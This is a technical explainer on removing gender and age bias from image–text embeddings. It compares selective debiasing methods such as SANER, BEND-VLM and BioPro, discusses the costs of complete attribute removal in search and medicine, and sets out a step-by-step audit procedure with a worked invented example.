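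A user who searches for "a photo of a female doctor" has requested a gender. Removing all gender information would give this query the same embedding as "a photo of a male doctor". *SANER* reports a test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that uses a CLIP text encoder to encode its prompts. With the original encoder, every picture showed the gender named in the prompt. After a projection that removed the subspace spanned by gendered prompts, only 58% of the pictures for female prompts and 79% of those for male prompts did. Complete removal would have been worse, because both prompts would have produced the same mix of men and women, and the two percentages would have added up to 100 instead of 137.

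In the third situation, the attribute is correlated with evidence the task needs. Grey hair is a sign of age, so an edit that removes age completely must also remove grey hair, even if someone is searching for it. Gender and facial expression overlap in a similar way, which may be why emotion recognition got worse after Wang, Ma and colleagues debiased their images.

Medicine provides the clearest examples, because many diseases are more common in one group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use a known bound to show what complete removal costs there. Suppose an enlarged heart is present in 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. If the embedding contains no information about age, a classifier that uses only the embedding must flag the same share $r$ of both groups. Its error rate in a group with disease rate $\pi$ is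 then at least $|\pi-r|$, and adding the two groups gives

$$e_{\text{old}}+e_{\text{young}}\ge|\pi_{\text{old}}-\pi_{\text{young}}|=0.2$$

As in the example where 60% of the women and 20% of the men were nurses, a better classifier cannot avoid these errors.

Removing age only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids the bound, but it can hide other differences. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. If the embeddings of sick patients must look the same in both groups, a severe case from one group gets the same embedding as a milder case from the other, so a doctor could no longer use the embedding to decide who needs treatment first.

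### Deciding from the words of a query

A search engine can leave gender in the embeddings of its photographs and remove it only from queries that do not ask for it. "Female doctor" then still has something to match. SANER, which stands for societal attribute neutralizer, trains a small network to make this distinction. It works in four steps:

1. A program takes captions of people from COCO and replaces words such as "woman" with neutral ones. "A woman is eating salad" becomes "A person is eating salad".
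2. It also writes a female and a male version of each caption.
3. The network adds a correction to the neutral caption's embedding, and training makes the result equally similar to the female and male versions. The loss is the standard deviation of these similarities. If they are 0.90 and 0.94, for example, the loss is 0.02.
4. Two further losses keep the embedding of the original caption, including its gendered words, close to where it was and close to its photograph.

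Training on 170,624 image–caption pairs took five hours on one graphics processor and needed no gender labels for the photographs. The table shows gender MaxSkew, multiplied by 100, for the top 1,000 FairFace results with CLIP ViT-B/16. The prompt tokens are from Berg and colleagues.

| Queries about | Unedited | Prompt tokens | Projection | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character, such as "smart" | 22.9 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
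| Occupations | 33.7 | 29.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Activities | 19.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 7.7 |

SANER reduced the skew for all three kinds of query, while projection increased it for occupations. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%, but it fell to 58.8% when training omitted the losses in the fourth step. The gains for age were smaller. For occupations, SANER lowered age skew from 121.1 to 112.6, and projection lowered it to 112.8.

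In Stable Diffusion, SANER kept the requested gender in every picture. It was less successful with neutral prompts, where the reported scores imply that, on average, 78% of an occupation's pictures still showed the same gender, down from 86%.

SANER has to assume that its list of gendered words is complete and that gender is irrelevant to any caption without one. The list omits "policewoman" and "girlfriend", even though both are on its list of words for people, so the program treats a caption about a policewoman as neutral. Training could then weaken the gender in that word, and a search for "policewoman" would return more men. Some words also have no good neutral version. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a filter that discards questions containing words such as "him", "mother" or "policeman".

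After training, the network processes every query without a separate check for gendered words. Whether it leaves a query unchanged depends on what it learned from COCO's captions, so unusual phrasing could cause mistakes even if the word list were perfect.

BEND-VLM, the earlier method by Gerych and colleagues, computes a separate edit for each incoming query, because the difference between a male and a female nurse may not lie in the same direction as the difference between a baby boy and a baby girl. A language model first rewrites the query for each gender. BEND-VLM subtracts the original query's embedding from each rewritten version's, groups the resulting vectors with the embeddings of general prompts such as "a picture of a man", and projects all the directions they span out of the query's embedding. It then makes the query equally similar to the 100 closest photographs of men and the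 100 closest of women in a labelled reference collection.

Gerych and colleagues tested the steps separately on searches for hair colours in CelebA. The last column is the AUC for the worst-served gender when the similarity scores have to pick out people with the right hair colour:

| Edit to CLIP ViT-B/16 | Gender MaxSkew | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.701 |
| Ordinary projection | 0.252 | 0.775 |
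| First step only | 0.299 | 0.772 |
| Second step only | 0.256 | 0.700 |
| Both steps | 0.191 | 0.772 |
| Both steps, with FairFace as the reference collection | 0.220 | 0.767 |

The first step accounts for the improvement in accuracy, and adding the second reduces the skew further. The first step can also have side effects. Removing gender from the same kind of search on FairFace increased racial skew, but using only the second step did not.

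BEND-VLM assumes that the query does not mention gender. Gerych and colleagues suggest using a language model or a list of terms to filter out queries that do. If "a male nurse" gets past the filter, the second step makes the query equally similar to men and women, and the user gets photographs of women. The step also assumes that the reference collection contains suitable people of both genders. The collection has no occupation labels, so if it has only a few male nurses, most of the 100 closest men will have other jobs, and BEND-VLM would compare female nurses with men in general.

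### Deciding from the strength of the signal

BioPro, the method by Lin and colleagues, is for models that caption photographs, so it can't use the words of a query to decide whether to keep gender. The caption should say "a person" if a skateboarder's gender is unclear, but can say "a woman" if one is clearly visible. BioPro measures how far the model's internal vector extends along the first gender direction, which it estimates from pairs of synthetic pictures. It removes the gender subspace from the vector if this value is below a threshold, and changes nothing if it is above.

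Lin and colleagues choose the threshold with COCO photographs that annotators have marked as showing a clear or an unclear gender. They fit one curve, $p_n$, to the lengths for unclear photographs and another, $p_e$, to those for clear ones. The threshold is the value of $\delta$ that maximises

$$\int_0^{\delta}p_n(x)\,dx+\lambda\int_{\delta}^{\infty}p_e(x)\,dx$$

The first term is the share of unclear photographs that BioPro edits, and the second is the share of clear ones that it leaves alone. A larger $\lambda$ should therefore lower the threshold and lead to fewer edits. But in the reported results, a larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer gendered words, which suggests more edits. The formula or the description of $\lambda$ may contain a mistake.

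The results for two captioning models show how often a caption contained a gendered word:

| Model | Edit | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Every photograph | 20.3% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Below the threshold | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | None | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Every photograph | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Below the threshold | 12.3% | 64.1% |

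For LLaVA-1.5, the threshold preserves 83% of the improvement on unclear photographs and avoids 37% of the loss on clear ones. The test half of the collection has about 1,700 unclear photographs and 5,400 clear ones, so even with the threshold, BioPro prevented roughly 225 guesses about gender but removed gendered words from about 620 captions of people whose gender was clear. Calling a woman "a person" is less serious than calling her "a man", so this may be a reasonable trade, but not for a user who searches the captions for "woman".

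BioPro relies on the component being longer when gender is clearly visible than when it is unclear. This could fail if the surroundings also lengthen the component. A skateboard, for example, could push an image of a skateboarder of unclear gender above the threshold, and the model would still write "man". Estimating the direction from pairs of pictures that differ only in gender should reduce this problem, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a linear edit may not fully separate gender from content.

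They do not use the threshold for image generation. With the FLUX generators, all the methods they tested produced the requested gender at least 99.8% of the time, including the kind of projection that did badly in Stable Diffusion. But that projection barely reduced bias. On neutral prompts, it lowered the more common gender's share of an occupation's pictures from 93.2% to 92.3%. BioPro, with an extra term that pushes pictures towards the less common gender, lowered it to 67.8%.

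A method from July 2026, *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, makes the decision from similarity scores. For each query $q$, the program finds the closest match $y^*$ and compares their similarity with the average similarity between $y^*$ and a set $A$ of prompts such as "a photo of a male person". It applies debiasing if

$$s(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}s(a,y^*)<0.02$$

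Suppose the photograph that best matches the query "a doctor" has a similarity of 0.27 to the query and 0.26 to the gender prompts. The difference is 0.01, so debiasing is on. For "a dog", the similarities might be 0.30 and 0.18, a difference of 0.12, so debiasing stays off.

The program then retrains the query's encoder for a few steps and restores it before the next query. A photograph earns a reward for being more similar to the query than average, as judged by a larger CLIP model. When debiasing is on, it also pays a penalty if it resembles a group that is over-represented among the 1,024 closest photographs. The results for age, with UTKFace and CLIP ViT-B/16, show why the choice of queries matters:

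| Training during the search | Age MaxSkew | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 68.3% |
| Reward for similarity only | 0.604 | 70.4% |
| Penalty for every query | 0.149 | 54.0% |
| Penalty only when debiasing is on | 0.151 | 70.4% |

Applying the penalty to everything lowers ImageNet accuracy by more than 14 points, and the selective version avoids this loss. Much of the selective version's gain over unedited CLIP comes from using a larger model as judge. In the gender tests, accuracy rose to 70.4% with the larger judge but only to 68.7% with one of the same size. A query that triggers debiasing takes 467 milliseconds instead of 4.5.

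The rule can tell people from objects, since it turned debiasing on for 99.9% of UTKFace queries and 0.1% of ImageNet queries. But it turns debiasing on even when a query names a gender, as in "a photo of a male doctor", because such a query is close to the gender prompts. The similarity reward limits the damage. Among the top ten FACET results for queries that name a gender, the share with the right gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2% with the reward and to 53.2% without it.

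Its other mistakes have visible causes. Debiasing stays off when the scene dominates the closest photograph, so the results remain skewed. It turns on for some pictures of objects that also contain human figures, such as figurines on a cake. The threshold must also suit the encoder. With BLIP, another image–text model, a threshold of 0.02 turned debiasing on for only 86.2% of UTKFace queries and for 8.1% of ImageNet queries.

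None of these methods detects when an attribute is informative. A search for "a person with grey hair" does not mention age, so SANER's approach would make its embedding equally similar to images of young and old people. The reward method would go further and try to balance the ages of the results, promoting people whose hair is not grey. The sign of this mistake is that skew improves while the results match the query less well.

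### Should the embedding contain gender at all?

The argument for complete removal is that a system cannot favour a gender it has no information about. Parikh and colleagues state that if the embedding $Z$ is statistically independent of the group $A$, any score computed from $Z$ alone is also independent of $A$, so a classifier using that score predicts each class at the same rate for both groups. This also covers future classifiers, which matters to a company that gives its embeddings to outside developers. Selective methods such as SANER and BEND-VLM don't offer this protection, because they leave gender in the photographs' embeddings and anyone can train a classifier that uses it.

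However, the guarantee requires complete independence, and nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of the attribute even after LEACE. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known removal methods failed to remove the attribute. They suspect that some of the benefits reported for these methods came from removing only part of it.

Successful removal can create new differences between groups. Parikh and colleagues used a method that passed their probes to compare removal with removal among people who share the same true label. The table gives some of their results, which come from tabular personal and regional data, not images. The parity gap is the demographic-parity gap for the positive class, and the error gap measures how much error rates differ between groups.

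| Data | Information removed | AUC | Parity gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | None | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| US census | All | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| US census | Within each label | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | None | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | All | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Within each label | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| US communities and crime | None | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
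| US communities and crime | All | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| US communities and crime | Within each label | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Complete removal nearly eliminated the parity gap, as the proof implies, but it widened the error gap and made the predictions much less accurate. Removal within labels reduced accuracy only slightly, but it did not narrow the error gap in the third dataset. The conflict grows with the difference between the groups. Parikh and colleagues enlarged that difference in some versions of the data by deleting positive examples from one group.

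Complete removal is also specific to one population. If a disease later becomes more common among women, embeddings that had the same distribution for both sexes will no longer match, even if the encoder and the disease's appearance stay the same. Removal within labels still works after this change, because the embeddings of sick women still match those of sick men, and the embeddings of healthy women still match those of healthy men.

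Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, add that removing an attribute may require using it. In the example with eight photographs, LEACE moves the embedding of every man in one direction and of every woman in the other, so hiding gender can involve treating men and women differently.

The case for selective editing is stronger for a search engine. Users search for women, men, children and older people, and Lian and colleagues count respecting a gender named in the prompt as part of a model's usefulness. Complete removal always fails these users, while a selective method fails them only when it misclassifies the query. A company that sorts photographs of job applicants has no legitimate query that names a gender, so the ability to search for one is only a risk, and removing it may be worth some loss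 of accuracy. A diagnostic system needs evidence that correlates with age and sex, so removing these attributes within each diagnosis is the better starting point, provided that doctors check whether this hides the severity of the disease.

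## Checking an embedding after debiasing

A debiased embedding can pass the test its designer chose and still show bias on other tests. An audit therefore needs several checks, starting with the embeddings and ending with the results that people see.

| Step | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited embeddings | Either probe clearly beats one trained on shuffled labels |
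| 2. Cluster the images that were most biased before the edit | The clusters still match the groups |
| 3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on a dataset that played no part in fitting the edit | The scores are much higher than on the first dataset |
| 4. Measure the intended task | The loss could exceed a limit set in advance |
| 5. Compare other attributes, combinations and small groups | A gap widens, or there are too few photographs to tell |
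| 6. Remove the same number of random directions instead | The results improve about as much |
| 7. Train a new classifier on the edited embeddings | The old gap returns |

A failed step rules out a particular claim about the edit, but the edit may still be useful. For example, a search engine can return fairer results even if a neural network could detect gender in its embeddings.

### New probes, linear and nonlinear

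If a probe trained before the edit becomes less accurate, that doesn't show that the attribute has been removed, because the probe's weights fit the old embeddings. Suppose a linear probe has 97% accuracy and its boundary passes through the origin. Multiplying every embedding by −1 would drop its accuracy to 3%, but a new probe trained on the flipped embeddings would score 97% again.

The auditor should apply the edit to separate training and test sets of photographs, train a new probe on the training set and score it on the test set. Park and colleagues also use a third set to choose each method's settings. They penalise settings that push the probe's accuracy below its score with shuffled labels, because a probe that is reliably wrong has also picked up the attribute.

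After a linear edit, a nonlinear probe can often still recover the attribute even when a linear probe can't, as happened with LEACE on CelebA. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found the same with chest X-rays. After LEACE, a small neural network could still classify patients as male or female from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder, with an AUC of 0.994.

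Because a single nonlinear probe may be too weak, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try several and report the highest accuracy. On text embeddings, the best earlier methods still left the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than always guessing the largest group. (The highest of several scores is partly luck, so the shuffled-label baseline should also be the highest of several.)

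Edits designed to stop nonlinear probes need the linear check too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions alike. They minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, which for men $x$ and women $y$ is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),\qquad k(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

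Take the earlier example with men at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average zero, so linear probes fail, but with $\sigma=1$ the squared discrepancy is about 0.75, whereas identical distributions would give zero. In practice, training only makes the discrepancy small, so the group means may still differ. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore offer a version that applies a form of LEACE first.

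*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that its edit hides an attribute from every nonlinear classifier, assuming perfect reconstruction and complete independence across the population. A network trained on a finite sample is unlikely to meet those conditions exactly, so a new probe is also needed to check whether the attribute can still be predicted from its output.

### Clusters that survive the edit

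Step 2 comes from *Lipstick on a Pig*, in which Gonen and Goldberg tested two sets of debiased word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a gender direction from one set. The other, GN-GloVe, was trained to store gender in the last coordinate, which users can drop.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors, and sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters. They also trained a new nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others:

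| Test | Direction removed, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| New classifier is correct | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

The reason is that removing one direction barely changes how similar most words are to each other. If $b$ is the removed direction, the dot product of two edited vectors is

$$u'\cdot v'=u\cdot v-(b\cdot u)(b\cdot v)$$

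If two words have a similarity of 0.60 and gender components of 0.2 each, removing those components lowers their similarity to 0.56. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such debiasing methods mostly hide bias. Their results show that gender information survives, but not all of it is prejudice. The most female-biased words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased include "rookie" and "training camp", so the clusters may partly separate clothing and motherhood from sport. Merging the clusters completely would mean deleting information about those subjects. Gonen and Goldberg warn, however, that a program sorting job applications could use such associations to favour men without any explicitly gendered word.

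Wang, Ma and colleagues ran the closest image test, in which they clustered celebrity photographs. They report no new probe, and their clusters matched gender poorly even before debiasing, so the test would be unlikely to detect a failure.

For photographs, counting neighbours is likely to be more sensitive than clustering, because it can reveal gender even when lighting or pose determines the two main clusters. Gonen and Goldberg found that the share of male-biased words among a word's nearest neighbours still had a correlation of 0.69 with the word's original bias after debiasing, compared with 0.74 before. An auditor can count how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours show someone of the same gender, leaving out other pictures of the same person. In a large balanced collection, about five would match by chance.

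A clustering score is weaker evidence that debiasing worked if the method used that score to choose how to edit the embedding. *Double-Hard Debias* does this for word embeddings by testing which component lowers clustering accuracy most when removed, then removing it.

In step 3, the auditor applies the edit unchanged to a second dataset and trains new probes there. This test matters because debiasing on one dataset can increase bias on another, as when Zhang and colleagues' training against racial bias on UTKFace increased racial skew on FairFace. If the edit fails on the second dataset, refitting it there helps to find the cause. If the refitted edit works, the original direction was specific to the first dataset. If it also fails, the method is probably inadequate.

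### Other attributes and small groups

The strength of an edit can decide whether it passes step 5. When Zhao and colleagues removed five race directions from CLIP embeddings, a gender probe stayed at 94.7% and an age probe fell only from 60.2% to 59.9%. Removing ten directions lowered the gender probe to 68.3% and the age probe to 47.5%. An audit of the five-direction version is therefore weak evidence about the ten-direction one.

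Combinations of attributes need their own check because opposite differences in accuracy can cancel out in the averages. Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of younger women and older men, but only 60% of older women and younger men. With equal numbers in each group, accuracy averages 70% for men, women, younger people and older people. Comparing one attribute at a time would miss the 20-point gap between younger and older women.

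Combining attributes also makes the groups smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, with accuracy around $p$, an auditor needs roughly

$$n=\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

photographs per group. For an accuracy near 70%, this gives:

| Photographs per group | Smallest difference likely to be detected |
|---|---|
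| 30 | 33 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 400 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |
| 5,000 | 3 points |

FACET has 29 older guards, so a comparison with an equally small group could miss a gap of 20 or even 30 points. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 8,200 photographs per group.

Comparing the same photographs before and after the edit can require fewer photographs, because only those whose result changed affect the comparison. Suppose that, among 100 older women, the edit corrects 8 labels and makes 2 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, but if corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen 11% of the time, so the gain could easily be luck.

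Parikh and colleagues warn that fairness gaps are also sensitive to the choice of threshold, which can change an audit's conclusion. An auditor should therefore fix the threshold on separate photographs or report results for several thresholds.

### Random directions and intervals

For step 6, the auditor uses the random-direction control from amnesic probing, training new probes and running all the task tests for each random draw. Five random directions in a 512-dimensional embedding contain only about 1% of the variance on average, so this is a weak control.

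A stricter control is to shuffle the gender labels and rerun the whole procedure, including estimating the direction. The difference of means between shuffled groups tends to lie along the directions in which the photographs' embeddings vary most, so removing it is a fairer comparison than removing a random direction.

Every figure in the audit also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws photographs at random with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats this hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Askari and Golnari used 500 resamples and drew whole patients instead of single X-rays, because images of the same patient are not independent. For celebrity photographs, the auditor should likewise draw people instead of single photographs. If the auditor refits the probe or the edit each time, they must resample the training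 and test sets separately, or copies of one photograph could end up in both.

An edit may have done harm even if the measured change is not statistically significant. If accuracy fell by 0.5 points with an interval from −2.5 to +1.5, a loss of 2 points is still plausible. Askari and Golnari use equivalence tests for a similar problem, concluding "no association" only if the whole interval lies within limits chosen beforehand. An auditor who can tolerate a 1-point loss should likewise check that the whole interval is above −1.

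### Does a better embedding score mean fairer results?

The evidence on whether bias measured in an embedding predicts bias in later tasks is mixed, and much of it comes from language models. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that existing bias measures for these models do not correlate with unfair allocations in later tasks. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared bias measured in the representations with bias measured in later tasks across 19 models, and noted that earlier studies disagreed.

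For CLIP, association scores track skew in zero-shot retrieval, but both are computed from the same cosine similarities. Ghate and colleagues' study of 131 CLIP models relates bias to downstream accuracy, so it does not settle whether association scores predict downstream bias. Probe scores are poor predictors even of retrieval results. Zhao and colleagues' subspace projection lowered probe accuracy far more than SFID did, yet the two methods gave nearly the same retrieval results.

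*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cautions that a probe can also succeed when a classifier doesn't use the attribute. Steps 1 to 3 are therefore best for judging what someone could extract from the embeddings, and steps 4, 5 and 7 for judging how people fare.

### When a new classifier brings the bias back

In the LEACE experiment with biographies, refitting the profession classifier to the edited embeddings brought back much of the gap between men and women.

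Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from image embeddings, then trained new classifiers to detect disease. They measured how often the classifiers labelled sick patients healthy. With embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a medical image–text model, the difference in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054. They fitted LEACE on all patients, including the test patients, so the benefit for new patients might be smaller.

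Studies of fine-tuning show that bias can survive new training, although they start with a biased encoder instead of a debiased one. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, trained a network to classify CelebA faces as young or old, using a sample with too many older men and younger women. They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that one on equal numbers of young and old men and women. The network still tended to label men old and women young, probably because the frozen layers had already mixed evidence of age with evidence of gender.

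Salman and colleagues also explain how a bias can survive when training starts from existing weights. For a linear classifier, the gradient for one example is

$$(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i)\,x_i$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Every update is a multiple of a training example. A hundred photographs can therefore change the weights along at most 100 of 512 dimensions, and the classifier keeps any bias that lies in the other 412.

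In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned all layers of a ResNet-50 first trained to recognise gender, and of three control networks first trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. After fine-tuning on 1,024 CelebA images, they measured the difference in false positive rate between women and men. The gender-trained network was more biased than every control for 4 of 11 attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, and no more biased than the controls for the other 7. The difference disappeared with about 512 training images for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags.

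Changing the new training data helped more than choosing a different starting network. In the eye-bag test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a network pretrained without labels had a difference in false positives of −0.46. When women's share in the training images was raised to 30%, the difference shrank to −0.27 and the AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was −0.05 and the AUC was 0.85. Reweighting the existing images instead of collecting more had a smaller effect, shrinking the difference from −0.45 to −0.17 at 40%.

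*Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) compared six pretrained models, measuring how similar pictures of men or women were to pictures of objects such as surfboards in each model. Its Bias Transfer Score is the rank correlation between these similarities before and after fine-tuning. The study found that supervised models kept their biases more often than self-supervised ones, and that larger fine-tuning datasets were more likely to add new biases. The score can stay high even if a bias weakens, because halving every similarity would leave the ranking unchanged.

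For step 7, the auditor should train the same classifier on the edited and unedited embeddings, using the labels the real system will use, and compare the gaps. If the gap returns, rebalancing the training data is worth trying before a stronger edit.

### A verdict on an invented audit

Suppose a photo agency uses LEACE to remove gender from its embeddings. It tests the edit on 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose photographs it did not use for fitting. All of these figures are invented:

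| Measure | Before | After | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New linear probe for gender | 96% | 53% | 51% to 55% after the edit |
| New neural-network probe for gender | 97% | 84% | 82% to 86% after the edit |
| Skew in the top 100, neutral queries | 0.30 | 0.15 | Change of −0.19 to −0.11 |
| Recall@1 | 58.0% | 57.6% | Change of −1.4 to +0.6 points |
| Older female doctors recognised, out of 40 | 50% | 60% | Change of −4 to +24 points |
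| Gender gap of a newly trained occupation classifier | 12 points | 11 points | Change of −3 to +1 points |

Rerunning the procedure with shuffled gender labels gives a skew of 0.29, and a random ranking scores 0.08.

The agency can say that the edit made its search results less skewed for neutral queries, because the interval excludes zero and the control shows that general damage does not explain the drop in skew. It cannot call the results unbiased, since they are still well above the skew of a random ranking. Recall probably fell by no more than 1.4 points, but if the agency had set a limit of 1 point, the edit has not been shown to meet it.

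A neural network still identifies gender in 84% of photographs, so the claim that the edit removed it is false. The figure for older female doctors does not show an improvement. The edit may even have made recognition slightly worse for them, but 40 photographs are too few to tell. There is also no good evidence that classifiers trained on the edited embeddings will be fairer, and the audit did not test race or a second collection. The agency could reasonably use the edit in its own search engine if it can accept a possible loss of recall, but it should not sell the embeddings to other companies as gender-free.
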